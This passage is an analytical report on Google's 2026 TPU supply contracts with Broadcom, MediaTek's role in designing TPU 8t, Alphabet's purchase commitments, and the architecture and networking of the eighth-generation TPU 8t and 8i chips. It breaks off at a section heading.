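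Google released TorchTPU as open-source software on October 20, 2026. According to Simpson, the team had by then checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, ran without special preparation, and some of Google Cloud's largest customers were using the software in production. Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models through a PyTorch-based program. The headline implies that the chips are in Meta's own buildings, though the deals reported so far are for rented capacity. These reports are good evidence that PyTorch users can now work on TPUs, but they came too late to have influenced Anthropic's 2025 orders.

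### MediaTek as a second design partner

The Information reported on March 17, 2025, that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek on the next version of the TPU, due for production in 2026, according to Reuters' *Google preparing to partner with Taiwan's MediaTek on next AI chip* (2025). People involved in the project said Google chose MediaTek because it had a strong relationship with TSMC and charged less per chip than Broadcom. Google was also keeping Broadcom, which had been its only partner on the chips for several years. Google, MediaTek and Broadcom did not respond to Reuters.

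Early reports differed on which chip this was. TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025) called it the seventh generation, but a month later Google announced Ironwood as the seventh generation. The chip in the reports was still a year from production, so it more likely belonged to the eighth.

Google would do most of the design itself, according to Android Central's *Google could be peering in MediaTek's direction*. MediaTek would handle the input/output modules, which manage communication between the main processor and other components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly partnering with MediaTek for next-generation TPU production* (2025). MediaTek's lower price may therefore partly reflect a smaller job, with Google's engineers doing more of the work Broadcom would otherwise have done.

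Even a modest discount would matter, though. By March 2025, Omdia had estimated that Google spent $6 billion to $9 billion on TPUs in 2024. A 10% discount would have saved $600 million to $900 million a year, and Google was about to buy many more chips. Lower cost as a motive also fits the 2023 dispute, which was about price. MediaTek's ties to TSMC could also help Google get scarce packaging capacity.

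By December 2025, Broadcom's investors were worried that its customers would do more of the chip work themselves. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Tan about customer-owned tooling and how Broadcom's share of the work at its largest customer would change. Tan called customer-owned tooling "an overblown hypothesis". He argued that chip technology keeps changing and Nvidia keeps improving its GPUs, so an AI company that tried to do all the chip work itself would use up resources it needs to compete on models. This is a reasonable argument against Google designing the whole TPU in-house, but it doesn't apply to MediaTek, because Google could hire another specialist without doing all the chip work itself.

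### Broadcom's $73 billion of AI orders

On the same call, Tan said that Broadcom had more than $73 billion in undelivered AI orders, which it expected to ship over the next 18 months. That is about $49 billion a year, nearly two and a half times its AI revenue in fiscal 2025. About $20 billion of the backlog was for network switches, optical parts and other components. The remaining $53 billion or so was for XPUs, including TPUs.

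Tan did not give Google's share of the backlog. Anthropic's two orders came to $21 billion, so they made up more than a quarter of the backlog if Broadcom had yet to ship most of the racks. The backlog also included orders for TPUs that Google would use itself or rent out.

Tan described the $73 billion as a minimum, since customers order six months to a year ahead and could still add to it. Broadcom's shares still fell after hours, which Dolphin Research's *AVGO (Trans)* (2025) attributed to management's cautious tone. Profit margins were one concern. Kirsten Spears, Broadcom's finance chief, expected rack sales to lower gross margin, just as costly memory does, because Broadcom passes on the cost of many parts in the rack.

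Another concern was what would happen after the 18 months ended in mid-2027. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether Broadcom would keep selling racks at the same rate after 2026. Tan answered that it depended on how much computing customers needed by then, and said, "Your guess is probably as good as mine." Broadcom's agreement with OpenAI didn't settle the question either. The two companies had announced plans for 10 gigawatts of chips, mostly between 2027 and 2029, but Tan described this as an agreement about their direction, separate from their chip programme, which would include firm commitments.

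### What each side stood to gain from a long contract

Broadcom needed orders beyond mid-2027, which Tan admitted on the call he couldn't predict. It was building a large advanced-packaging plant in Singapore, which Tan justified by security of supply as well as cost, and it kept asking TSMC for more capacity on its newest processes. A plant like that takes years to pay for itself. Broadcom probably wanted a long contract with Google partly to make such spending less risky, though this is an inference.

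Broadcom probably also wanted to limit how much work MediaTek could take. Tan did not say so, and he played down the idea that customers would leave. But Google, his largest customer, had reportedly found a cheaper partner, and Broadcom's work on the next few generations of TPUs was most at risk. A contract in early 2026 would come just as Google was choosing who would design its TPUs for 2028 and 2029.

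Google's best-documented motive is a lower price, but even that evidence comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information in 2023 and 2025. Google could use MediaTek as a credible alternative in negotiations with Broadcom. It may have offered Broadcom several years of business in return for a discount, but this is a guess.

Google more likely wanted assured supply, although this motive is also inferred. It had promised Anthropic more than a gigawatt in 2026, was negotiating with Meta, and needed TPUs for Gemini and its search engine. If a new TPU arrived late, Google could fall short on all of these. Broadcom had built TPUs for about ten years and had already reserved manufacturing capacity for a large volume of AI chips, while MediaTek had not yet delivered a TPU. Google could save money by using MediaTek for some chips, but relying on it for all of them would have been risky.

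Anthropic's growth gave Google and Broadcom a further reason to plan for the long term. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its next TPU deal, for capacity from 2027, and described it as deepening its work with both Google Cloud and Broadcom. Google had to know who would make the chips before it could promise them that far ahead, and Broadcom needed assurance that Google would still be its customer to reserve the wafers and memory.

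## April 2026: what the agreement commits each side to

Neither company has published the contracts. Outsiders know their terms from one sentence in the April 6 filing and from what Broadcom's Hock Tan has since told analysts. Alphabet's accounts contain some indirect evidence of how much Google has promised to spend.

### One sentence, two contracts

Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will "develop and supply" Google's future generations of custom TPUs. Broadcom will therefore do design work as well as deliver chips, as it has under the turnkey model. This wording does not specify who will buy the memory or own the masks, so Google could probably take over some of the purchasing without ending the contract.

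"Generations" is plural, so the contract covers at least two. Google brings out a new TPU every year or two, so it would introduce between two and five from 2027 to 2031. Broadcom did not claim to have won all of them, and its sentence would still be accurate if another company helped design half.

Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, Broadcom will supply "networking and other components" for Google's next-generation AI racks. Broadcom did not list the components, but they are likely to be parts it already sells for AI data centers, such as switch chips, network cards and lasers. The contract does not cover whole racks, which fits Tan's statement to analysts in June, reported by MarketBeat, that Broadcom was selling only chips.

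In a typical supply assurance contract, the seller reserves capacity, and the buyer promises to take a minimum amount or pays in advance. Broadcom has not said what Google gave in return. To supply Google, Broadcom needs wafers and memory from other companies. Two months after the filing, Tan said Broadcom had secured enough of both for 2026 and 2027 and was still working on 2028 and 2029.

Broadcom probably earns a higher margin on sales under the networking contract than on TPU sales. Kirsten Spears, then its finance chief, said in June that custom chips such as TPUs have lower margins, while AI networking has "very rich margins".

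In the same filing, Broadcom wrote that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Broadcom attached no such condition to Google's contracts, which is mildly reassuring for its shareholders, but contracts of this size usually contain conditions that companies leave out of a short public notice.

### Whether 2031 applies to the TPUs

The words "through up to 2031" come at the end of the sentence, right after the description of the networking contract, so the natural reading is that they limit only that contract. But they could apply to both contracts, since the grammar allows either reading.

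Reuters applied the 2031 date to both the chips and the other components, reporting that Broadcom would supply them "through 2031". It also left out the words "up to", which make 2031 the latest possible end date. Broadcom might stop supplying some components sooner, or Google might have the option to extend the contract a year at a time.

Broadcom used plainer wording three months later for a similar deal with Apple. According to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of July 6, the two companies agreed to expand their collaboration "through 2031" under new long-term agreements. Broadcom will develop and supply custom chips for multiple generations of Apple products. The date clearly applies to the whole collaboration, and there is no "up to". Since Broadcom gave a simple end date for the Apple deal, it probably had a reason for the more hesitant wording in Google's case.

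Tan's later remarks make it less clear that the two contracts are separate. In June he spoke of a single long-term agreement covering "multiple generations of TPUs and AI networking". If Broadcom's management thinks of the contracts as a package, both may well end at the same time. But Tan did not mention 2031 on that call or the next one. On September 2 he said that successive generations of TPUs would meet Google's growing demand in 2028 and 2029, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

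The TPU contract therefore probably lasts until at least 2029. It may well last until 2031, but Broadcom has not actually said so.

Even if it does, Google won't have to wait until 2031 to choose another partner. Given how long a TPU takes to develop, it would have to choose a partner for a 2032 chip in 2029 or 2030. Broadcom could still be shipping large numbers of TPUs then, while another company designed their replacement.

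### Why Broadcom filed under "Other Events"

Broadcom reported the contracts under Item 8.01 of the form, "Other Events", rather than Item 1.01, which covers material definitive agreements. Under US disclosure rules, this choice doesn't imply that the contracts are provisional or unimportant.

A material definitive agreement is one that creates enforceable rights or obligations important to the company. The company has to report it under Item 1.01 only if it signed the agreement outside the ordinary course of business. Chip companies sell chips in the ordinary course of business, so a sales contract can be binding and worth billions without falling under Item 1.01. The exception is a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as one to sell the major part of its products. Companies can voluntarily use Item 8.01 to report events they think shareholders would want to know about.

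By choosing Item 8.01, Broadcom implied that it did not consider itself substantially dependent on the Google contracts. That position is reasonable given its sales. In the quarter ended May 3, AI products brought in 49% of its revenue, and networking accounted for almost 40% of that AI revenue. Custom AI chips for all customers therefore brought in about 30% of total revenue, and Google's TPUs were only part of that.

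The position may become harder to defend. In the following quarter, custom AI chips made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or about 41% of its total revenue. All of that came from six customers. Tan told analysts he was glad to have only six, because each needs so much joint planning of chips, memory and data center sites. With so few customers, losing one would also hurt shareholders.

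Broadcom also reported the Apple agreements under Item 8.01, which suggests it routinely reports large customer contracts this way. In both filings, it used nearly the same legal paragraph to warn that actual results may differ materially from its forward-looking statements, so readers can't infer anything specific about the Google contracts from that warning.

The choice affects how much the public learns. Item 8.01 did not require Broadcom to summarize the material terms or file the contract. Under Item 1.01, it would have had to provide the summary and would normally have had to file the contract later, with sensitive parts redacted.

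### What the companies have not disclosed

The table compares the April filing with what Tan has said since.

| Term | April 6 filing | Tan's later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | No figure | A "very substantial" amount (June), then tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year (September) |
| Price per chip | No information | No information |
| Number of chips or gigawatts | No information | No figure for Google |
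| Exclusivity | No information | Tan expects "some diversity of sources" |
| Number of TPU generations | "Future generations" | "Multiple generations", including those for 2028 and 2029 |
| Exit terms and penalties | No information | No information |

The missing exit terms are especially important because they determine how much of the deal is firm. Suppose Google agreed to buy $30 billion of chips a year for five years, or $150 billion in all. If it could cancel on six months' notice, only about $15 billion would be firm at any time, but the whole $150 billion would be firm if it had to pay whether or not it took the chips. Broadcom could truthfully describe either contract as long-term and very substantial.

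Tan gave no gigawatt figure for Google's own purchases on either call, though he did give figures for other customers. On the June call he said that OpenAI was contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, and that Meta expected to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and had already ordered the first gigawatt.

### A commitment in dollars

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading on April 6, according to Reuters. The same filing contained the Anthropic news, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the Google contracts.

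The contracts did not end investors' worries about MediaTek and other possible rivals. On the June 3 call, Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said there was a lot of concern about Broadcom's share of Google's business and asked whether the agreement gave Broadcom a fixed amount or a share. Tan replied that it was "very substantial in dollars". He said Broadcom would like to win every design in the TPU programme but fully expected Google to use other sources too, because Google's need for computing was growing so fast.

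This is the most informative statement either company has made about the terms. Tan's phrase "our commitment from them" means that Google has also promised something to Broadcom. He had an easy chance to say that Broadcom had a guaranteed share, but he didn't. Investors were worried about that, so he would surely have mentioned one if it existed. His remark about winning designs suggests that Google still chooses a partner separately for each new chip, or at least for some chips.

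A dollar commitment and a guaranteed share can look the same in the first year and very different later. In an invented example, Google spends $40 billion on TPUs in the first year. One version of the contract commits Google to buy $30 billion a year from Broadcom, and the other commits it to give Broadcom 75% of its TPU spending. In both cases Google buys only what it has promised, which is $30 billion in the first year.

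| Google's yearly TPU spending | Broadcom's sales with a $30 billion commitment | Broadcom's resulting share | Broadcom's sales with a 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $30 billion | 75% | $30 billion |
| $60 billion | $30 billion | 50% | $45 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 30% | $75 billion |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | 100% | $22.5 billion |

A dollar commitment protects Broadcom against a slump in Google's spending but doesn't guarantee it any part of Google's growth. If spending grows to $100 billion, Google can keep its commitment while Broadcom's sales stay at $30 billion, so Broadcom's share falls from 75% to 30% and other design partners get the remaining $70 billion. If spending instead drops to $30 billion, Google has to give all of it to Broadcom.

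A dollar commitment is therefore a sensible compromise. Broadcom is assured a certain income, and Google can bring in cheaper partners for any spending above that amount. Broadcom's Tan was describing the same arrangement when he said he expected "some diversity of sources."

A commitment in dollars also does not fix the number of chips. At $15,000 each, $30 billion buys 2 million chips, but if higher memory prices raise the chip price to $20,000, it buys only 1.5 million. If Google starts buying the memory for its TPUs itself, as Sina reported in November, and that cuts Broadcom's price to $10,000, Google would have to take 3 million chips to spend $30 billion. The contract may adjust the total for such changes, and both sides had good reason to ask for that because memory prices were rising so fast.

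### How large the commitment might be

Tan gave the first rough figure on September 2. He said Broadcom expected to supply Google with "multi-tens of billions of dollars" worth of TPUs every year for several years under the agreement. That means at least $20 billion a year, as much as all of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2025. The minimum total would be $60 billion over three years or $100 billion over five. Tan spoke only of TPUs, so networking parts would probably add to that.

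Tan said Broadcom was "planning to deliver" these amounts, which is weaker than "commitment", the word he used in June. Google's contractual minimum could be well below the amount Broadcom plans to ship.

Broadcom's order figures also suggest that much of the commitment had not yet become firm orders by May. The company received just over $30 billion of AI orders from all its customers in the quarter that included the April filing. Even three years of TPUs at the minimum rate would cost Google twice that. Broadcom most likely counts Google's purchases as orders only when Google asks for particular chips, which customers usually do six months to a year ahead.

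Analysts' estimates of Broadcom's total AI business allow a rough check. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated that Broadcom's customers planned about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for fiscal 2027 and 20 for fiscal 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for roughly 21 of those 30 gigawatts and Meta for 3, which leaves about 6, or a fifth of the total, for Google and two customers that Broadcom has not named. Broadcom expects about $345 billion in AI revenue over the two years, and a fifth of that is $69 billion, or about $35 billion a year.

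This estimate assumes that every gigawatt brings in the same revenue, which is unlikely. Tan also warned that customers might not get all 30 gigawatts into production in time, and the $35 billion covers the two unnamed customers as well as Google. Still, the result is consistent with Tan's "multi-tens of billions" and suggests that Google's yearly purchases are closer to $20–30 billion than to $80–90 billion.

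Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the same call why Google wasn't buying more, since it kept saying it was short of computing capacity. Tan talked about how Broadcom helps Anthropic and OpenAI raise money, but did not explain Google's purchases. Google may be getting more of its chips from other partners, or it may lack the sites and power to use more of them, but it isn't clear from either call which explanation is right.

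### Google's side in Alphabet's accounts

If Google has made a firm promise to spend tens of billions of dollars with Broadcom, Alphabet should be reporting it as a purchase commitment. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines this as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the supplier has not yet delivered. The commitment stays off the balance sheet until delivery, so investors have to look for it elsewhere in a company's reports. Large AI companies also count their commitments differently, which makes the totals hard to compare.

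Alphabet's contracted future spending commitments rose from $149.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $811.0 billion on June 30, 2026, according to its quarterly report, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that close to $500 billion of the increase came in the three months after March 31. Broadcom disclosed its contracts in the first week of that quarter.

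The timing suggests a connection, but Google was clearly signing large supply contracts before April. The total must already have passed $300 billion by the end of March, about twice its level three months earlier. Google kept signing contracts afterwards, and the total reached $924.4 billion on September 30, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). An October report in Hong Kong's 信報, *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, gives a figure of more than $1 trillion, which also includes future lease payments and other obligations.

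In its year-end note, *Commitments and Contingencies*, Alphabet listed $7.7 billion of long-term commitments, all for licensing content. In the June version it listed $707.0 billion on contracts with more than a year left to run, mostly for long-term supply agreements "to secure future production capacity" for computing equipment and inventory components. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Alphabet chose to list, since the June figure also includes energy contracts. But an increase this large must mostly reflect new supply deals, and Alphabet's description of the supply agreements fits a contract with Broadcom well.

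The commitments could also be to many other suppliers, and Alphabet does not name any in the note. The total covers chips, data centers, electricity, inventory and content, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google also buys Nvidia's GPUs, and because memory was so scarce, it had good reason to sign long contracts for memory too.

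Tan's figure suggests that Broadcom could account for about 16% to 40% of the nearly $500 billion that Alphabet added in the June quarter. The TPU contract would come to $80 billion at $20 billion a year for four years, or $200 billion at $40 billion a year for five years. The rest of the increase would go to other suppliers and other kinds of purchase.

Broadcom's share of the total could be even smaller, because when a contract has variable terms, Alphabet counts only the minimum quantity or price that it can't cancel. If Google promised to buy at least $10 billion of TPUs a year but planned to buy $30 billion, the total would include only the $10 billion a year.

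In its report, Alphabet expects "generally" to fulfil its long-term supply agreements and content licences through 2030, while Broadcom's networking contract could run "up to 2031". These dates are compatible, because "generally" allows for exceptions and the Broadcom contract could end early. But Alphabet would more naturally have named 2031 if Google had promised to spend large fixed sums with Broadcom that year. Google's firm obligations therefore probably shrink or end before the last possible date in Broadcom's filing.

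The commitments partly overlap with Alphabet's capital spending, although it reports the two separately. When a server on order arrives, Google pays for it and the cost becomes part of that year's capital spending. Alphabet planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and $200.7 billion of its June commitments were short-term. The remaining $610 billion was for later years, equal to about three years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Google has therefore already committed a good part of its budget for the rest of the decade.

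That commitment is a risk for Google if demand for AI computing falls short, because Google would still owe the money in a year when it needed fewer TPUs. Alphabet added a warning about its "large, long-duration commercial agreements" in *GOOG 10 Q Q1 2026* (2026), signed three weeks after Broadcom's filing. If Google, a supplier or a customer failed to meet its obligations, or the industry ran into trouble, Alphabet could face extra liabilities and have "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Alphabet did not mention Broadcom, and the agreements it was warning about include guarantees for other companies' data centers, but a dollar commitment to a chip supplier carries the same kind of risk.

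## April to September 2026: the eighth-generation TPUs and who designed them

On April 22, 2026, sixteen days after Broadcom disclosed its contracts, Google announced two new TPUs, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Google had roughly alternated between the two kinds of chip before, but this time it introduced both in the same year. Each chip can also do the other's work, but less efficiently. Google named only its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, as a design partner, so the press had to work out which chip was Broadcom's and which was MediaTek's, and much of it got them backwards.

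### What Google announced

Most of the figures below come from Google's technical account, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Speeds are for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, and the 8i system's total is one chip's speed multiplied by 1,152.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Training large models | Running models, especially reasoning models |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
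| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM speed | 6,528 GB a second | 8,601 GB a second |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Most chips in one superpod or pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Peak speed of the whole (exaflops) | 121 | 11.6 |
| Network between the chips | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Performance per dollar against Ironwood, according to Google | Up to 2.7 times | Up to 1.8 times |

Google also claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both chips, and nearly three times its computing performance per superpod for 8t. The superpod gain is much smaller when both chips use 8-bit numbers. Patel and Singh put an Ironwood superpod at 42.5 exaflops with 8-bit numbers. Google's figure for 8t uses 4-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so an 8t superpod would reach about 60 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or 1.4 times Ironwood's speed.

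The price-performance figure for 8t may have the same problem. The chip's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 2.7 times Ironwood's in 8-bit arithmetic, which matches the gain per dollar that Google claims. Google did not explain its method, so this could be a coincidence. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and some steps in training need more precision than that, as Google's engineers acknowledged in August at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A customer who trains mostly with 8-bit numbers would probably see much less than a 2.7-fold gain.

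TPU 8t has 12.5% more HBM than Ironwood, but the memory is about 11% slower. According to an analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, Google accepted slower memory to get more working chips at a lower cost.

### Why the two jobs need different chips

Google could accept slower memory in 8t because a training chip processes a large batch of examples at once, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to all of them. In inference, a chip can also fetch a weight once for many users' requests, but then each user waits longer.

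To keep its arrays busy, TPU 8t has to perform about 1,930 operations on every byte it fetches from HBM, while TPU 8i needs only about 1,170. For a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, 8i can read them all in 16 milliseconds and 8t in 21. That limits 8i to about 61 tokens a second for a single user, and 8t to about 47.

The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood. This memory holds the intermediate results that a model needs again for each new token. Reading them there is much faster than reading them from HBM, and a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers must read many of them.

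Inference also involves many small exchanges of partial results between chips. TPU 8i has a new circuit, the Collectives Acceleration Engine, that adds up these results. It sits on the input/output die, a separate piece of silicon beside the network links, so incoming data no longer has to travel to the main processor dies first. Google claims this cuts the on-chip part of the delay by up to a factor of five.

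TPU 8t instead keeps the SparseCores of earlier TPUs, which fetch scattered entries from very large tables. Google also aims for the chip to do useful work more than 97% of the time, up from 93% when Google trained Gemini 2.5. On a superpod of 9,600 chips, a gain of four percentage points equals the full-time work of 384 chips.

### How a message crosses a torus

TPU 8t uses the three-dimensional torus of earlier training chips. In a block of 64 chips, arranged 4 by 4 by 4, positions are numbered 0 to 3 in each direction. A message from chip (0, 0, 0) to chip (1, 3, 2) first moves one step in the first direction. It then gets from 0 to 3 in the second direction with one step backwards, because each row closes into a loop. Two steps in the third direction bring the total to four hops. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes Google's routing in the same way, one direction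 after another.

Any two chips in this block are at most six hops apart, because a message never has to go more than halfway round a loop. In an 8 by 8 by 16 block of 1,024 chips, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. *Shiftfly* (2026), which proposes a different TPU network, infers from Google's public descriptions that the longest route in a full 8t superpod is about 33 hops.

Long routes matter little in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. They matter more for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, spread over the chips. Each token goes to only a few experts, which could be on any chip, and the model can't finish processing the token until their results come back.

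### How Boardfly shortens the route

Google designed Boardfly for this kind of traffic. It has three levels:

- A board holds four chips, and each chip has a direct link to the other three.
- A group consists of eight boards, with copper cables between every pair of boards.
- A pod consists of 36 groups, and optical circuit switches link every group to every other.

The longest route between two chips is seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024 chips. Suppose a chip sends a message to a chip in another group, and the optical link between the groups starts from a different board. The message first moves to the chip on its own board that has the copper cable to that board. The second hop crosses the cable, the third reaches the chip with the optical link, and the fourth crosses to the other group. The message then needs up to three more hops of the same kind to reach its destination.

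Boardfly can't grow nearly as large as a torus, though. Each board has 16 outside links and uses 11 of them within its group. The remaining five per board give each group 40 links, of which it needs 35 to reach all the other groups. Forty links per group could directly connect at most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. A training system of 9,600 chips would need more links on every chip or longer routes. In the existing pod, Gupta and Mugazambi count at most 1,024 of the 1,152 chips as active, and the rest are presumably spares.

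Google claims up to 50% lower delays for communication-heavy work. *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for chip architects, provides some support for this from a simulation. The assistant compared the torus and Boardfly networks on a mixture-of-experts model, with the same batch size and the same division of the model across the chips. The network limited the speed with the torus, while arithmetic limited it with Boardfly.

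### Virgo and the links between superpods

Messages between 8t superpods travel over Virgo, a separate network for the training chips. Earlier TPUs used Google's general data center network for this, and Virgo has up to four times the bandwidth. It has two layers of switches, and a message passes through at most three switches, going from the first layer up to the second and back down to the first.

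The number of chips that two layers can connect depends on how many ports each switch has. With four-port switches, each first-layer switch uses two ports for chips and two for links to the layer above. Each second-layer switch can reach four first-layer switches, so the network connects eight chips. With 512-port switches, the same calculation gives 512 × 256 = 131,072 chips. Google's figure for Virgo is 134,000 chips, or about 14 superpods, so Virgo probably uses switches of roughly this size. The calculation is approximate because Google divides Virgo into several parallel networks so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others.

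Virgo can carry 47 petabits a second between its two halves, which is less than one terabit a second per chip. A chip's direct links to other TPUs carry 19.2 terabits a second, so engineers have to keep the heaviest traffic inside a superpod.

Google has not named the suppliers of these networks in its technical account, and the evidence for Broadcom's role varies by component. Google designed the optical circuit switches itself. The SerDes in 8i are almost certainly Broadcom's, since Hock Tan named SerDes and chip-to-chip links among the technologies that keep Google as a customer. MediaTek probably supplied the SerDes in 8t.

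Broadcom may also make the switch chips in Virgo. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, told analysts in September that "pretty much all" of the large cloud companies that build XPUs with Broadcom use its Tomahawk 6 switch chip, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*. Tomahawk 6 handles about 100 terabits a second, enough for roughly 500 ports of 200 gigabits each, which is about what Virgo needs. But Kawwas did not mention Virgo, and other companies make large switch chips. The April networking contract covers "next-generation" racks, but Broadcom did not say whether that includes the eighth generation.

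### Tan's comparison with Vera Rubin

On the same call, Tan said 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses, the Vera Rubin GPU", Nvidia's newest. He did not mention a model, a price or a test result, and Broadcom sells 8i.

His claim doesn't match the rated specifications when the chips are compared one to one. Tom's Hardware lists Vera Rubin at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training, about 3.5 times the speed of 8i. Both have 288 gigabytes of HBM, but Nvidia's newer memory delivers 22,000 gigabytes a second, about 2.6 times as much as 8i's. Vera Rubin could read the 140 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example in 6 milliseconds, compared with 16 for 8i.

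Tan's claim is easier to defend for whole systems. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack links 72 GPUs and peaks at about 2.5 exaflops. A Boardfly pod with 1,024 active chips peaks at about 10.3 exaflops. The pod has four times the peak speed but uses 14 times as many chips, so the comparison depends on how much each chip costs and how much power it uses. A mixture-of-experts model too large for one rack might well run better on the pod.

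Testing the claim would require running the same model on both systems at the same response time and comparing the tokens per dollar or per watt. The gains Google published in April don't test it because they are all measured against Ironwood. Google evidently sees a use for both products. Amin Vahdat, by then its head of AI infrastructure, said at the April event that Google was among the first customers for Vera Rubin, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

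### Who designed which chip

In April, Tom's Hardware and heise online both attributed the training chip to Broadcom and the inference chip to MediaTek. Both hedged with phrases such as "understood to be" and "reportedly", and neither said where the information came from.

A week after the announcement, Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) instead linked MediaTek to the training chip, 8t. According to Counterpoint, Google designed 8t's compute die, MediaTek provided the input/output die, and Google took over buying the HBM. The firm called 8t Google's first major step away from Broadcom's turnkey model. Counterpoint didn't name its sources either, but its account was more specific and fits the 2025 reports that MediaTek would handle input and output.

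MediaTek came close to confirming this on its earnings call the next day, April 30. Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, said that MediaTek's project seemed to be the training chip, judging by what its customer had just announced. Rick Tsai, MediaTek's chief executive, neither confirmed nor corrected this. In the transcript published by MediaTek (2026), Tsai replied that both chips could do the job and that "whether it's a T or I" mattered less than total demand. MediaTek describes the customer only as a large US cloud company, but the letters Tsai used match the names of Google's chips.

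Tan was the first executive to say which chip was Broadcom's and which was MediaTek's. On September 2, he said that Broadcom was shipping 8i "ahead of the MediaTek version v8T". He was telling investors about a product his own company was delivering, so his statement about 8i is about as reliable as any evidence could be without a statement from Google. He knows less about MediaTek's work and had a reason to make it look slow, but he had no obvious reason to name the wrong chip.

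The dates support him too. Broadcom began production shipments of 8i in its third fiscal quarter, which ran from early May to early August. On July 31, MediaTek (2026) told investors that production of its first AI accelerator would begin in the fourth quarter of the year. Google had announced only two chips, and MediaTek's therefore can't be the one that Broadcom was already shipping.

Broadcom therefore worked on 8i. MediaTek very likely worked on 8t, although neither MediaTek nor Google has confirmed this by name in these statements. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian chip suppliers, also attributed 8i to Broadcom and 8t to MediaTek in November, according to TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*. It is less clear whether Broadcom also contributed circuit blocks, rack parts or anything else to 8t.

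"Designed" also overstates either company's part. Google decided what both chips would contain, and if Counterpoint is right, it did even more of the work on TPU 8t than it usually does with Broadcom. That would explain how Google could trust a newcomer with the chip that trains its most important models. TPU 8t was probably also the safer chip to hand over, because it is the smaller of the two and keeps the familiar torus.

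The mistake has persisted. In November, 三立新聞網's *看好聯發科！第四季拉貨跳升 摩爾投顧蔡慶龍曝「關鍵數字」* (2026) quoted a Taiwanese stock adviser who still described MediaTek's chip as the one for inference. In December, Peddie's *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets* (2026) credited MediaTek with the SerDes die in Ironwood. That is hard to reconcile with MediaTek's description of its 2026 chip as its first AI accelerator, and Peddie may have confused Ironwood with 8t.

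### Sunfish and Zebrafish

Sources also disagreed about the code names. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* used Zebrafish for 8i, while Counterpoint used it for 8t. The broker KGI's *2Q26 results preview* (2026) listed Zebrafish among MediaTek's projects, with revenue expected to start in the fourth quarter of 2026.

If Zebrafish is MediaTek's chip and MediaTek's chip is 8t, then Counterpoint has the names right and Sunfish is 8i. StorageReview may have assumed that MediaTek had the inference chip. Google used neither name in its April accounts, so when an analyst's note mentions "Zebrafish", it helps to check which company the analyst links it to.

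### Three nanometers or two

Reports also differ on which process TSMC uses to make the chips. Tom's Hardware says both use TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, while heise online wrote that TSMC "apparently" makes at least the compute dies with its newer 2-nanometre technology. The newer process fits more transistors into the same area and makes chips that use less power, though the nanometre figures are product names, not measurements. Google's April accounts of the chips do not mention the process.

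Remarks on MediaTek's April call suggest that 8t uses a 3-nanometre process. Tsai described a phone chip due at the end of the third quarter as "our first 2nm product", and a Morgan Stanley analyst referred to the successor to 8t, MediaTek's next AI chip, as the 2-nanometre project. Neither remark is conclusive, because MediaTek might not count a compute die that Google designed as its own product, and the analyst could be wrong.

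Both chips are probably 3-nanometre designs, but there is less evidence for 8i because Tan did not mention its process in September. Heise online's report is weak evidence for 2 nanometres, since it also gave 8t four HBM stacks, whereas Google showed six at Hot Chips. Six is clearly right, because the stacks in 8i hold 36 gigabytes each and six of those make the 216 gigabytes in 8t.

### Which chip shipped first

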